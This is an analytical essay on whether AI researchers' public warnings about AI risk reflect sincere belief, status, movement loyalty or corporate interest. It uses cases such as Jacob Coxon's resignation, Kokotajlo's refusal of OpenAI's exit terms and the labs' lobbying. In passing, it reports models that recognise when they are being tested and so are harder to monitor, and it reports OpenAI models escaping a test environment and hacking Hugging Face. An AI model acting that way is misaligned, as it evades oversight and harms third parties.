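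Fame among strangers may matter less to a researcher than standing among colleagues. At most companies, an employee who announced that the product might kill everyone would lose colleagues' respect, but at Anthropic many colleagues agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and added that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). If a senior employee can say this and keep his job, employees can voice the fear without losing much esteem inside the company.

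Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that it could help to justify pushing ahead. His colleagues may have liked this remark less, because those who have decided to stay and race carefully would hear it as an accusation of making excuses. He could have left it out if he wanted their approval.

The career account fits some people better than others. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, criticised the company as he left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. He moved from one frontier lab to another, so we can infer little from his departure about how much income he would have sacrificed. Daniel Kokotajlo went from OpenAI to leading the AI Futures Project, the small group behind "AI 2027". The jobs that Coxon has mentioned are closer to Kokotajlo's than to Leike's, and would probably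 pay much less than training models at Anthropic. They might still suit him better, and someone who was already tired of the work would lose less overall by leaving than the difference in pay.

### Goertzel's argument that the belief came first

Newspapers mostly told Coxon's story as a conversion. The title of Booth's (2026) TIME interview describes him as someone who helped build powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic and now fears it could kill us. Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence, thinks this gets the order of events backwards. He admits he took the story more or less at face value until his son looked into the details.

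In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) summarises what really happened as "long-time AGI doomer invades Big Tech". In this account, Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he worked on a frontier model. He then followed the advice that the movement's career service, 80,000 Hours, had been giving for years to take a job at a leading lab and change it from within. Goertzel says Coxon went public when the moment was right, with the support of the movement's network and its experience in handling the media. Goertzel describes Coxon's agenda as advocacy, and sees his hope of doing work like the AI Futures Project's as consistent with that.

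Goertzel also explains why such a movement would care so much about AI. Its "longtermist" wing argues that most of the good anyone can do lies in the far future, because trillions of people may live then. On this view, preventing a catastrophe that would cut off that future matters more than almost anything that happens to the eight billion people alive today. Most longtermists think advanced AI is the most likely cause of such a catastrophe. If AI proved harmless, they would lose their most important task, so Goertzel's readers may conclude that longtermists would be slow to notice if it were.

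The effective altruism movement depends less on AI being dangerous than it might seem. Effective altruists also give money for malaria nets and campaign for farm animals, and longtermists worry about engineered pandemics as well as AI. The movement could survive if AI turned out to be safe, although some of its organisations could not.

Goertzel concedes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", that changing the labs from inside "isn't a stupid idea, really", and that it is "fine" that Coxon saw the companies from a movement's point of view. He objects that Coxon and the press misleadingly presented a long-standing believer as an alarmed technician, but he largely doesn't dispute Coxon's sincerity.

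The evidence for the biography is weak in places. Goertzel infers Coxon's earlier convictions largely from his links to institutions and programmes that effective altruist donors have funded. He found some of these links online, took others from another organisation's reading of a foundation's filings, and describes one detail as "online gossip". Even if the links are accurate, they don't show what Coxon thought about AI at the time, since people accept money and hospitality from institutions whose views they don't share.

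Coxon's choice of work also fits the theory poorly. Goertzel reports Coxon as saying that he spent three years at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text and becomes more capable. Someone who joined a lab to restrain it would more naturally apply to the safety or policy team. Goertzel could reply that a pretraining researcher is a far more impressive defector than a policy analyst, and that Coxon may have known this. But Coxon would then have spent three years speeding up the thing he feared so that people would believe him later, which is a demanding plan to attribute to anyone without evidence.

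Even if Goertzel is right about all of it, the mission account still differs from the status account in what the person gets. A researcher who resigns for fame receives the fame himself, but if he resigns to prevent a catastrophe and succeeds, he benefits no more than anyone else. To say that the mission "repays" him is to say that he cared more about the outcome than about his company shares, which is roughly what his defenders mean when they call him sincere.

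Devotion to a cause does give people a reason to exaggerate, though. A campaigner who believes the chance of disaster is 10% may talk as if it were 50%, because he thinks nobody will act on 10%. This would be threat inflation without a financial motive, and it is the most serious charge the mission account can support.

In his best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and put this before the end of the decade. Hubinger told readers that Coxon was correct and wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His restatement included no date, and neither man gave a probability in those sentences. A senior colleague who had not resigned therefore supported the core of the claim. The deadline has less support, and "the people building AI" covers many more people than Hubinger can speak for.

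### Prior belief and the converted insider

It matters whether Coxon was a convert, because a convert is a better witness to what goes on inside a lab. To use invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that work inside a lab reveals signs of serious danger that outsiders haven't seen. Suppose also that an employee who arrives with no opinion about AI risk has a 20% chance of resigning in alarm if the signs are there, and a 1% chance if they are not. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the employee's resignation raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 69%.

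An employee who arrives already afraid also has a 20% chance of resigning if the signs are there. But because he is primed to see danger, he has a 10% chance of resigning even if they are not. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 2, and his resignation raises the listener's estimate from 10% to 18%. He may be as honest and clever as the other employee, but his alarm is less informative because he might well have felt it without the signs.

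The believer's resignation is weak evidence about conditions in the lab because of what he already believed when he arrived, and it would be equally weak if he had worked there for nothing. His prior belief also partly protects him against the charge that he spoke for pay. If he feared AI before he had a lab salary or shares, they cannot have caused the fear. Any early support from effective altruist donors would be a weak financial motive for giving up shares that were probably worth millions.

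Critics who discover an insider's earlier convictions therefore have a good argument against the story that he changed his mind, and they often present it as an argument about his motives. They have moved from the company version of the interest explanation to the selection version.

Coxon made more modest claims about his inside knowledge than some of the coverage did. Mills ends by placing him among people who have seen the most capable AI up close and are warning about what they saw. But in the same interview, Coxon said he had *not* seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what the company would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Gizmodo reports that he admitted he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

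He drew on his work for one observation, that models now recognise when someone is testing them. He called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" and worried that it makes the models harder to monitor. The rest of his case is an argument about competition, which outsiders can assess without trusting him. Evidence that he feared AI all along weakens the headlines more than it weakens that argument.

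### The dispute over the PR firm

On 24 September 2026, *Pirate Wires*, an online outlet covering technology, politics and culture, challenged Coxon's account of his campaign. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the outlet's announcement from X to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. According to the announcement, Coxon had insisted he was not working with any third-party organisations, but "familiar sources" said a public relations firm called DEY. was booking his interviews. The outlet wrote that the firm represents many prominent advocates of AI safety.

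One source, whom the outlet described as having direct knowledge, said that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, timed to overlap with Coxon's going public. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the development of superhuman AI to stop.

The sources are anonymous, and the announcement includes no response from Coxon or the firm to what they said. It paraphrases his denial without a date, so he could have denied working with anyone in the first days and accepted help later. The outlet also has a position in this debate, since its founder and editor-in-chief, Mike Solana, is a vice-president of Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. His role there gives readers a reason to want someone else to confirm the allegation, but by the reasoning applied to safety advocates, it cannot make the allegation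 false.

If the allegation is true, it is weaker evidence of motive than its tone implies. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone wants as many people as possible to hear him and would be foolish to refuse a publicist, though someone who wants to be famous would hire one too. The exclusive in the *Wall Street Journal* had already shown that Coxon planned his announcement with some care.

The detail about Soares is more revealing, because a movement trying to spread a message would have reason to share the attention with another guest on the same subject in the same week, and a man who wanted it for himself would not. If the anonymous source is right, the booking favours the mission account over the status account. It would also fit what Goertzel had written nine days before about an organised network.

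The denial is the more damaging part. If Coxon knew that the firm was working for him when he said he was working with nobody, he misled the public about his allies. Listeners could reasonably trust him less about things only he can confirm, such as what he saw at Anthropic or when he made up his mind. But that would still not make the shares he had given up a motive.

### When every motive counts as an interest

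A determined critic can name a reward to explain anything an AI researcher might do. If the researcher stays at the lab, he wants the salary. If he leaves and talks to journalists, he wants fame, and if he leaves and avoids them, he wants the respect of a small circle of believers. If he gives his shares away, he is serving his movement. Each of these explanations may be true of somebody, but together they make a theory that no behaviour could contradict, so a researcher's behaviour cannot be evidence for it.

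Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, pointed out this difficulty in the 1720s when he answered contemporaries who held that all conduct is selfish because even a generous person does what he himself wants. Butler replied that a desire can be mine without being a desire for my own advantage. A mother who goes hungry to feed her child is acting on her own desire, but her desire is for the child to eat. If we stretch "interest" to cover her, the claim that everyone acts from interest becomes true, but we learn nothing from it about how people behave.

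Karl Popper imagined a similar case, in which one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another sacrifices his life trying to save the child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain both by feelings of inferiority, since the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper saw this as a weakness in the theory, not the strength its admirers took it to be, because a theory that fits every possible observation gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

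Such a theory has a likelihood ratio of 1 whatever happens. If resigning and staying are equally probable under the theory that "he acted from some interest or other", then learning that he resigned doesn't change the theory's probability. The company version of the interest explanation is better because it makes a prediction that can fail. A critic who responds by adding status and mission to the list of interests can still call the motive "interest", but the explanation no longer makes that prediction.

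The remedy is for the critic to name the reward in advance, say who provides it, and say what conduct it would make unlikely. The claim that Coxon wanted to be famous can pass this test, because someone seeking fame would be unlikely to share the attention, hide his name or say things that his new audience dislikes. The claim that he was serving his movement also passes, provided that the critic says what the movement wanted and when he joined. That claim would be hard to reconcile with evidence that he had thought AI was safe until the summer of 2026.

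Defenders of safety advocates can make the same mistake from the other side if they say that believers prove their sincerity whether they resign or stay to work on the problem where it matters. The advice to change the labs from within makes this especially tempting, because sincere people who follow it can do whatever self-interested people would do. Defenders who count resignations as evidence of sincerity have to accept that staying is evidence against it, even if, as in the earlier calculation, that evidence is very weak.

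### Observations that separate status from belief

To distinguish belief from status as a motive, we need evidence of something that a believer would do and a status seeker would avoid. In the earlier calculation, belief ended up nearly twice as probable as status. One further observation that was three times as likely from a believer as from a status seeker would make belief between five and six times as probable.

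It is difficult for one act to dispel both the suspicion that someone is seeking status and the suspicion that they are serving whoever pays them. An anonymous warning counts against the first, because nobody becomes famous by signing a letter anonymously, as six of the thirteen signatories of a 2024 open letter from current and former lab employees did. But anonymity also protects the signer's job, so it is weak evidence against the second. Coxon gave his name and left Anthropic before his shares vested, which made it hard to argue that he was speaking for the company, but he could easily be accused of acting in his own interest.

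Private statements are another source of evidence, since someone who feigns alarm in public should sound calmer in private. A few have come out through litigation, including an email that Sam Altman sent Elon Musk in May 2015, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost certainly no. The email is consistent with the alarm he had published that February, but it is a poor test of whether that alarm was sincere. Musk was rich and well known for fearing AI, and Altman was about to found a laboratory with his support, so Altman had as much reason to sound worried in the email as in public. The most useful private statements are those made to someone who would rather hear that there is no danger, such as an investor or a sceptical colleague.

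The best available substitute in Coxon's case is testimony from people who worked near him. Hubinger's reply supports what Coxon said about beliefs inside Anthropic, but it concerns the staff in general and doesn't establish what Coxon himself was saying over lunch in July. Former colleagues at OpenAI could say whether he talked about extinction during his years there. Their recollections would also test Goertzel's biography better than any list of institutions.

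Some people give the same warning when hardly anyone is listening. They might raise it in an internal memo or with a regulator, and keep raising it after journalists have lost interest. Someone who believes the warning is more likely to do this than someone seeking status. Evidence of it is scarce, however, because warnings that attract no attention leave few traces. The people who give them are also missing from any list of famous resignations, so such a list makes those who warn, as a group, look more eager for attention than they are.

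Goertzel's argument also weakens the status account. If Coxon had feared AI for five years before he resigned, he held the belief for years when it brought him no public attention, and the fame of September 2026 can't explain an opinion from 2021. A critic may still say that the opinion won him friends in the movement. That is possible, but friends in London are a much smaller reward than 115 million views. The stronger Goertzel's evidence for the mission account, the less the status account can explain beyond the timing and manner of the announcement.

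Changes of mind may be the most informative evidence about motive. Someone who sincerely believes in the danger should lower their estimate of it when reassuring evidence arrives, even if doing so is embarrassing, whereas someone who depends on an anxious audience has a reason to keep it high. In the months after "AI 2027" appeared in 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project pushed back their forecasts for when the most powerful systems would arrive, which invited jokes about the title. A group that cared only about attention would have been wiser to keep quiet. The revision was more about when the danger would arrive than how large it was, so it is only moderate evidence that they would also announce a smaller danger.

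Altman's moves from alarm to reassurance and back are harder to interpret. Applying the test to him would require knowing what new evidence about AI, if any, prompted each one.

It is too early to apply this test to Coxon, who has been a public figure only since September. He has at least allowed for being wrong. Gizmodo reports that his idea of working for an auditor or a regulator was for a future in which AI does not get out of control. If the labs produce good evidence over the next few years that they can monitor their models, his audiences will be able to see whether he tells them so.

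None of these observations can detect whether status influenced a person's beliefs earlier. A student who spends several years among people who admire concern about AI may come to feel that concern sincerely. He would then say the same things in private as in public, sign letters anonymously and put up with being ignored. His sincerity would not remove this bias, which is the "knowledge bias" of the river experiment.

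## The reply that investors and employers can gain from restraint

Status and mission reward the person who speaks, but some critics look at the payer instead. They argue that a campaign that seems to hurt a company or donor may cost that payer very little, or even bring in money, in which case the warning was never against the payer's interest. How this could happen depends on whether the payer is a lab or a donor who owns shares in one.

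### Donors who own shares in what they oppose

There can be a good reason to pay for campaigns against frontier labs while owning part of one, even though it looks hypocritical. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, modelled a charitable foundation that wants to reduce some harmful activity. The foundation invests its endowment. An outside event then changes both the amount of harm and the value of the investments, and the foundation spends whatever it has on reducing the harm. If the foundation fights lung cancer and more people take up smoking, tobacco shares will probably rise just as there are more smokers to help. Buying extra tobacco shares for this reason is an example of what Roth Tran calls mission hedging.

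In the model, whether to move money from one asset to another depends on three things. Two of them matter to any investor: the difference in expected return and the difference in exposure to the market as a whole. The third is how far the company's own ups and downs coincide with the times when the foundation can do the most with an extra dollar. Ordinary investors diversify to get rid of those ups and downs, but a hedging foundation wants to keep some of them.

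The strategy works only if an extra dollar does more good when there is more harm. This is true of an advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit, since it helps 10,000 people in a country with a million smokers and 20,000 in one with two million.

Suppose a donor fears AI and has 100 units of money. The donor puts 20 into a frontier lab and keeps 80 in cash. The stake grows to 60 if AI booms and shrinks to 5 if it goes bust. The donor ends up with 140 in the boom and 85 in the bust, and so has more to spend when the danger is greater. Keeping everything in cash would leave the donor with 100 either way.

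Suppose also that the donor pays for a campaign that would cut the lab's value by 10% in the boom. The stake is then worth 54 instead of 60, so the donor loses 6 out of 140, or about 4%. An investor who had put all 100 into the lab on the same terms would lose 30 out of 300, or 10%. The hedging donor can tolerate the campaign much more easily, especially if it also reduces the danger the money was meant to address. But the donor still loses 6, and the hedge doesn't make the campaign profitable.

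Mission hedging weakens the claim that such a donor is making a great sacrifice, but it doesn't show that the donor cares only about money. The model assumes a foundation that wants less of the harm, and a donor who did care only about money would keep the shares and not pay for the campaign.

It may be hard to tell a hedger from someone who likes the investment. With these figures, the stake breaks even on average if the chance of a boom is about 27%. Anyone who thinks a boom is more likely than that has an ordinary reason to buy, and "hedging" may be an excuse. The test is whether the buyer spends more on reducing the danger after the shares rise, as a sincere hedger should.

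Mission hedging also fits AI less well than tobacco. Roth Tran's basic model assumes that buying the shares does not increase the harm. That is reasonable for a small purchase of tobacco shares from another investor, but someone who buys new shares in a private lab gives the lab money for computing power. And if AI advanced so fast that a catastrophe came before anyone could spend the extra money, having 140 would be no better than having 85. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that mission hedging was "a specific strategy for specific foundations", and found that foundations generally don't practise it.

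### Rules that weigh more on rivals

The usual accusation against companies is regulatory capture. Andreessen's "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" come from the economist Bruce Yandle, who reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s. He expected businesses to oppose the costly ones, but some businesses were afraid he would get rid of those rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle explained this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because their legal competitors had to shut. He also mentioned the weavers of medieval London, who got a clause into Magna Carta requiring all cloth to have the same dimensions as theirs.

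Bootleggers gained because they ignored the law, but a lab that asks for rules on AI expects to obey them, so it can gain only if the rules hurt its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) described how a firm can drive rivals out of an industry by making their business more expensive. Suppose a compulsory audit costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion, but 25% for a start-up that earns $20 million. The lab may be glad to pay if the start-up leaves the market and its customers have to go elsewhere.

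David Sacks makes this argument about Anthropic. In his October 2025 post accusing the company of "fear-mongering", he also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a later round of the dispute, in which Sacks compared a regulator for AI to the offices that license American drivers and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

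Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same charge against the leaders of rival labs in 2023. He said they were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. When Anthropic reported an AI-powered cyberattack in 2025 and Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm, LeCun posted in reply, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025). LeCun supports regulating uses of AI that affect people's rights, but not AI research.

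Both men had interests of their own. Sacks is a technology investor, and Meta was giving away models that stricter rules might have kept off the market. But whether their argument is right depends on what the rules would do.

The reply is weak for small start-ups, because the main laws exempt them. Senate Bill 53, which California passed in 2025, requires developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. According to a California Assembly analysis, it covers only developers that use an extraordinary amount of computing power and have annual revenues above $500 million. In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". An exemption like California's has that effect, whatever his reasons for supporting it.

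The charge is more convincing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot withdraw such a model or update its safeguards after release. A rule requiring developers to be able to do both would be easy for a closed lab to meet and might make open release impossible. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. LeCun went further and accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

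Amodei denies wanting this, and says the right rules would leave room for open models. He does support testing them as they approach the frontier. That is when they would be most dangerous if he is right about the risk, but also when they would start to take customers from Anthropic, so either motive would explain his position.

A rule can also favour large firms and still be worth having. Kahn points out that restaurant chains probably comply with food safety law more easily than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the law.

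### A race that neither company can leave alone

A company might also want restraint because competition is forcing it to do something it would rather not do. Suppose two labs, A and B, must each decide whether to race or hold back. The first number in each cell is what A gets, and the second is what B gets.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

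If B holds, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both held. A promise to hold would not help, because either could gain 1 by breaking it while the other kept it. A binding pact would help if the penalty for racing were larger than 1.

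So a lab can honestly say that it wants everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but calling for coordinated restraint is then no sacrifice, because the lab would gain 1 if its rival agreed.

Suppose a pact between two AI labs would raise each one's payoff from 2 to 3. Whether a lab's request for the pact is evidence that it believes AI is dangerous depends on where the gain comes from. If both labs are buying chips only to keep level with each other, the pact would save them money. It would then be a cartel, and the labs would want it even if AI were harmless. But the gain could instead come from lower risk. Each lab might make a profit of 5 when both race, less 3 for the risk of disaster, and a profit of 4 under the pact, less 1 for the risk. A lab that did not believe in the danger would compare only the profits and oppose the pact, so asking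 for it would be evidence of belief.

The American tobacco industry is an example of the cartel. In 1970 Congress banned cigarette commercials on radio and television, starting the following January. Anti-smoking announcements on the air had cut tobacco sales by nearly 7%, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. The companies were ready to give up their commercials together if the announcements stopped too. Cigarette sales then rose 4.1% from 1971 to 1973. Gideon Doron, a political scientist, called the ban "fully compatible with the self-interest of the tobacco industry". But the companies challenged the ban in court, and it opened the way to stricter laws.

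It is less clear that frontier labs would profit from a pact. They would save a lot on computing, but their investors have paid for growth. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026, which is hard to justify if its models stop improving. Amodei has also said he would prefer to slow only the best models and let the rest catch up. In the table, that is closer to holding while someone else races, and it would cost the leading labs more than a pact that froze everyone in place.

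Labs have occasionally paused work when their competitors did not. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. This is some evidence that labs aren't racing purely out of self-interest, though the damage to OpenAI's reputation from carrying on might have hurt it more than losing two weeks of training.

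An executive can also ask for coordinated restraint and lose nothing if everyone expects the government to refuse. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's answer to the labs in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

### Elon Musk and the 2023 pause letter

A pause is most useful to a company that is behind. In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, less than two weeks earlier. He announced the company in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

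The pause would have stopped OpenAI at once, while xAI, which had no model close to GPT-4, could have used the six months to catch up. In the table's terms, Musk was asking the others to hold while he prepared to race. He gave up nothing by signing, so his signature does not deserve the extra trust that people give to statements against interest.

Musk's interest in xAI doesn't show that he signed in order to help it. He had been warning about AI since 2014, long before he had this reason to slow OpenAI down, and someone with his stated views would have signed anyway. He was about equally likely to sign whether he was sincere or wanted to help xAI, so his signature is very weak evidence of his motive. His decision to start a lab counts more against his sincerity, though other founders have also said that they feared AI and wanted careful people to build it.

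His support for California's Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024 is better evidence that he meant it. By then xAI was training large models, and the bill would probably have applied to them. It would also have applied to his rivals, so it would have put him at only a modest disadvantage.

Musk's case supports the view that a call for restraint can serve the caller's business. It is much weaker evidence about the other signatories. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, neither of whom had a competing lab that would gain from the delay.

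### What the labs lobbied for

State bills are a better test than appeals for a global pause, because some of them pass. Speaking about OpenAI in September 2026, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, complained that technology companies say one thing and then pay lobbyists "to do the very opposite".

For a long time OpenAI behaved like a company that expected safety laws to cost it money. It opposed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, and *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* (Nguyen) reports that the company later asked the Trump administration for freedom from state laws. In April 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from civil liability for catastrophes, including some that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people (PPC Land). To qualify, a company only had to meet some basic transparency requirements. The following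 month OpenAI told the Illinois Senate, "we do not support the liability safe harbor" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*).

By July OpenAI had endorsed an Illinois rule that required outside audits, yet in August it objected to the audit requirement in a Massachusetts bill. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI's letter warned against "fragmented oversight" and said Massachusetts should consider something more like the Illinois rule. Two technology trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), called the Massachusetts audits premature and said the state should first find out whether qualified auditors existed. That is a reasonable question, but a company that wanted audits in order to burden its rivals would have had no reason to object to them.

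Anthropic's record is different. Amodei says it was "ambivalent" about Senate Bill 1047. According to The Decoder, it was the only major AI company to back Senate Bill 53 openly. It also supported the Massachusetts bill, *Senate No. 3224*, which would make large frontier developers, including Anthropic, pay for an independent audit every year and update their risk reports at least every 180 days. But both requirements would cost little for a company of its size, and neither would stop it from training a larger model, so its support is only weak evidence against the interest explanation.

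The disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI over safety laws is more informative. If these laws protected leading labs from everyone else, both companies should have wanted them. A critic can still make the narrower claim that the laws help Anthropic against OpenAI, because an audit is cheap for a company that already does most of the work it requires.

Political donations show the same division. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. Its rival Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic prohibited spending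 its money on elections, though a gift for other purposes can free up other funds for them. Amodei himself gave $1 million.

The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Brockman's donations are his own and not OpenAI's, but if OpenAI hoped to profit from safety laws, it would be odd for its president to help fund a campaign against a candidate who wrote one.

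### Whether alarm is good for business

This leaves open whether the warnings themselves bring in money. LeCun thinks they do, and told Axios in 2026 that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Fortune, 2026).

The investor Gavin Baker thinks the opposite. In August 2026 he complained that Amodei was turning the public against AI and making business difficult for AI companies, and asked him to be more positive. If alarm raised the industry's value, an investor might be expected to welcome it. Baker is only one investor, but he could point to opposition to data centres, which labs need to train and run their models. In the November elections voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Amodei replied that he did not think warnings were the main cause of the hostility, and blamed a "crisis of trust". Higher electricity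 bills and fear of losing jobs may matter more than fear of extinction.

Warnings about AI have not frightened customers away. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Kahn's report attributes the growth partly to demand for its coding tools. A business can test those tools in an afternoon, so it doesn't need warnings about human extinction to learn that they are powerful. Such warnings are more likely to have worked as advertising when the labs were young and had little to sell.

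## What departing researchers gave up

If alarm about AI changes a lab's value, a researcher who has left gains or loses only through the shares they still own. The financial cost of a resignation depends on which shares had vested, whether the company took any back, and what the next job paid. News reports are often unclear about these details and about the reasons for leaving. Of six departures often cited in this debate, one was over advertising and another was over values in general.

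| Person and lab | Held | Lost | Kept | Asked for | Did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Ten years' pay and part of a $44 million company sale | Future salary | Earlier wealth | No larger models until developers know they can control them | Gave public warnings; won a Nobel Prize in 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Vested shares worth about $1.7 million | Future pay; he expected to lose the vested shares too | The vested shares, if OpenAI kept its promise | More work on safety, freedom to criticise, regulation | Founded the AI Futures Project |
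| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | No figure published | Future pay | Any vested shares | Nothing specific | Planned to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | No figure published | Future pay | Any vested shares | Other ways to pay for ChatGPT, or outside control of users' data | Announced no new job at the time |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic, late August 2026 | No figure published | Future pay | Any vested shares | Disclosure, incident reports, outside assessment | Joined METR, which evaluates AI systems |
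| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | An unvested Anthropic grant and OpenAI shares | The whole Anthropic grant | The OpenAI shares | A slowdown enforced by governments | Campaigned for it |

### How to estimate a sacrifice

Headlines usually overstate the loss by giving the full value of the shares someone gave up, because many people would not have stayed long enough to collect them all. A better estimate is the value of those shares times the chance that the person would have stayed to receive them, minus any later earnings that staying would have ruled out.

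Suppose a lab promises a researcher $6 million in shares, which vest in four yearly instalments of $1.5 million, and each year there is a 25% chance that she would have left anyway because of exhaustion, dismissal or a better offer. Her chances of collecting the four instalments are 75%, 56%, 42% and 32%, so on average she would have collected about $3.1 million. If she resigns at the start to join a charity that pays the same salary but no shares, she gives up that amount. If she joins another lab whose shares are worth $3 million to her by the same method, she gives up less than $100,000. Jan Leike may have given up as little as that when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

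Shares in an unlisted company are hard to value. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until some time after the company's stock market listing. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ho advised his former colleagues to sell what they could, because he thought the price might halve and was unlikely to double. Anyone who agrees with Ho will believe they are giving up less than the official price suggests.

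Ho's advice went against his financial interest, since those shares were a large part of his wealth. But he doubted that AI would soon be able to improve itself, and he was starting a business to sell labs the kind of training data he thought they needed. People can speak negatively about a lab's shares for reasons other than fear of catastrophe.

A researcher's beliefs about AI also affect what his shares are worth to him. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone before he can spend the money, he should value $2 million in shares at $1 million. He therefore gives up less by resigning than a sceptic in the same job would. This makes a resignation more informative about what he believes, because a costly signal has to cost more for someone who doesn't mean it.

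The same sum also matters less to someone who is already rich. Economists often assume that losing half their wealth hurts people about equally, however much they start with. On that assumption, losing $1 million hurts a person who has $2 million about 13 times as much as a person who has $20 million.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit terms

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast the progress of AI. The following year he told Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety", according to a *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald carried in June 2024. Kokotajlo said that Altman claimed to agree, but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". He thought there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

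OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who saw the agreement, reported that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested shares. OpenAI could also bar former employees from the events where they could sell their shares, so even those who kept their shares might have been unable to sell them.

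These terms were unusual because employees generally regard vested shares as pay they have already earned. According to Business Insider, an employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take the shares back was "egregious and unusual".

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told the *New York Times* that his vested shares were worth roughly $1.7 million, a little less than the $2 million that Alexander gives, and that he was prepared to forfeit them all. He had earlier estimated that they made up about 85% of his family's net worth. These figures imply that the family had about $2 million and would have been left with about $300,000.

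His refusal is unusually good evidence of motive because he was leaving in any case, so signing would have let him keep the shares and lose only the freedom to criticise OpenAI. He was willing to give up $1.7 million for that freedom. He still could not reveal company secrets, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining remained in force.

He doesn't seem to have had a campaign ready. Soon after leaving, he wrote online that he wasn't sure what he would want to say about the company and that media attention scared him a bit. When sympathisers discussed raising money to cover some of his loss, he told them his family was doing fine and asked them not to worry. If he had expected the AI safety movement to repay him, he could have encouraged them instead.

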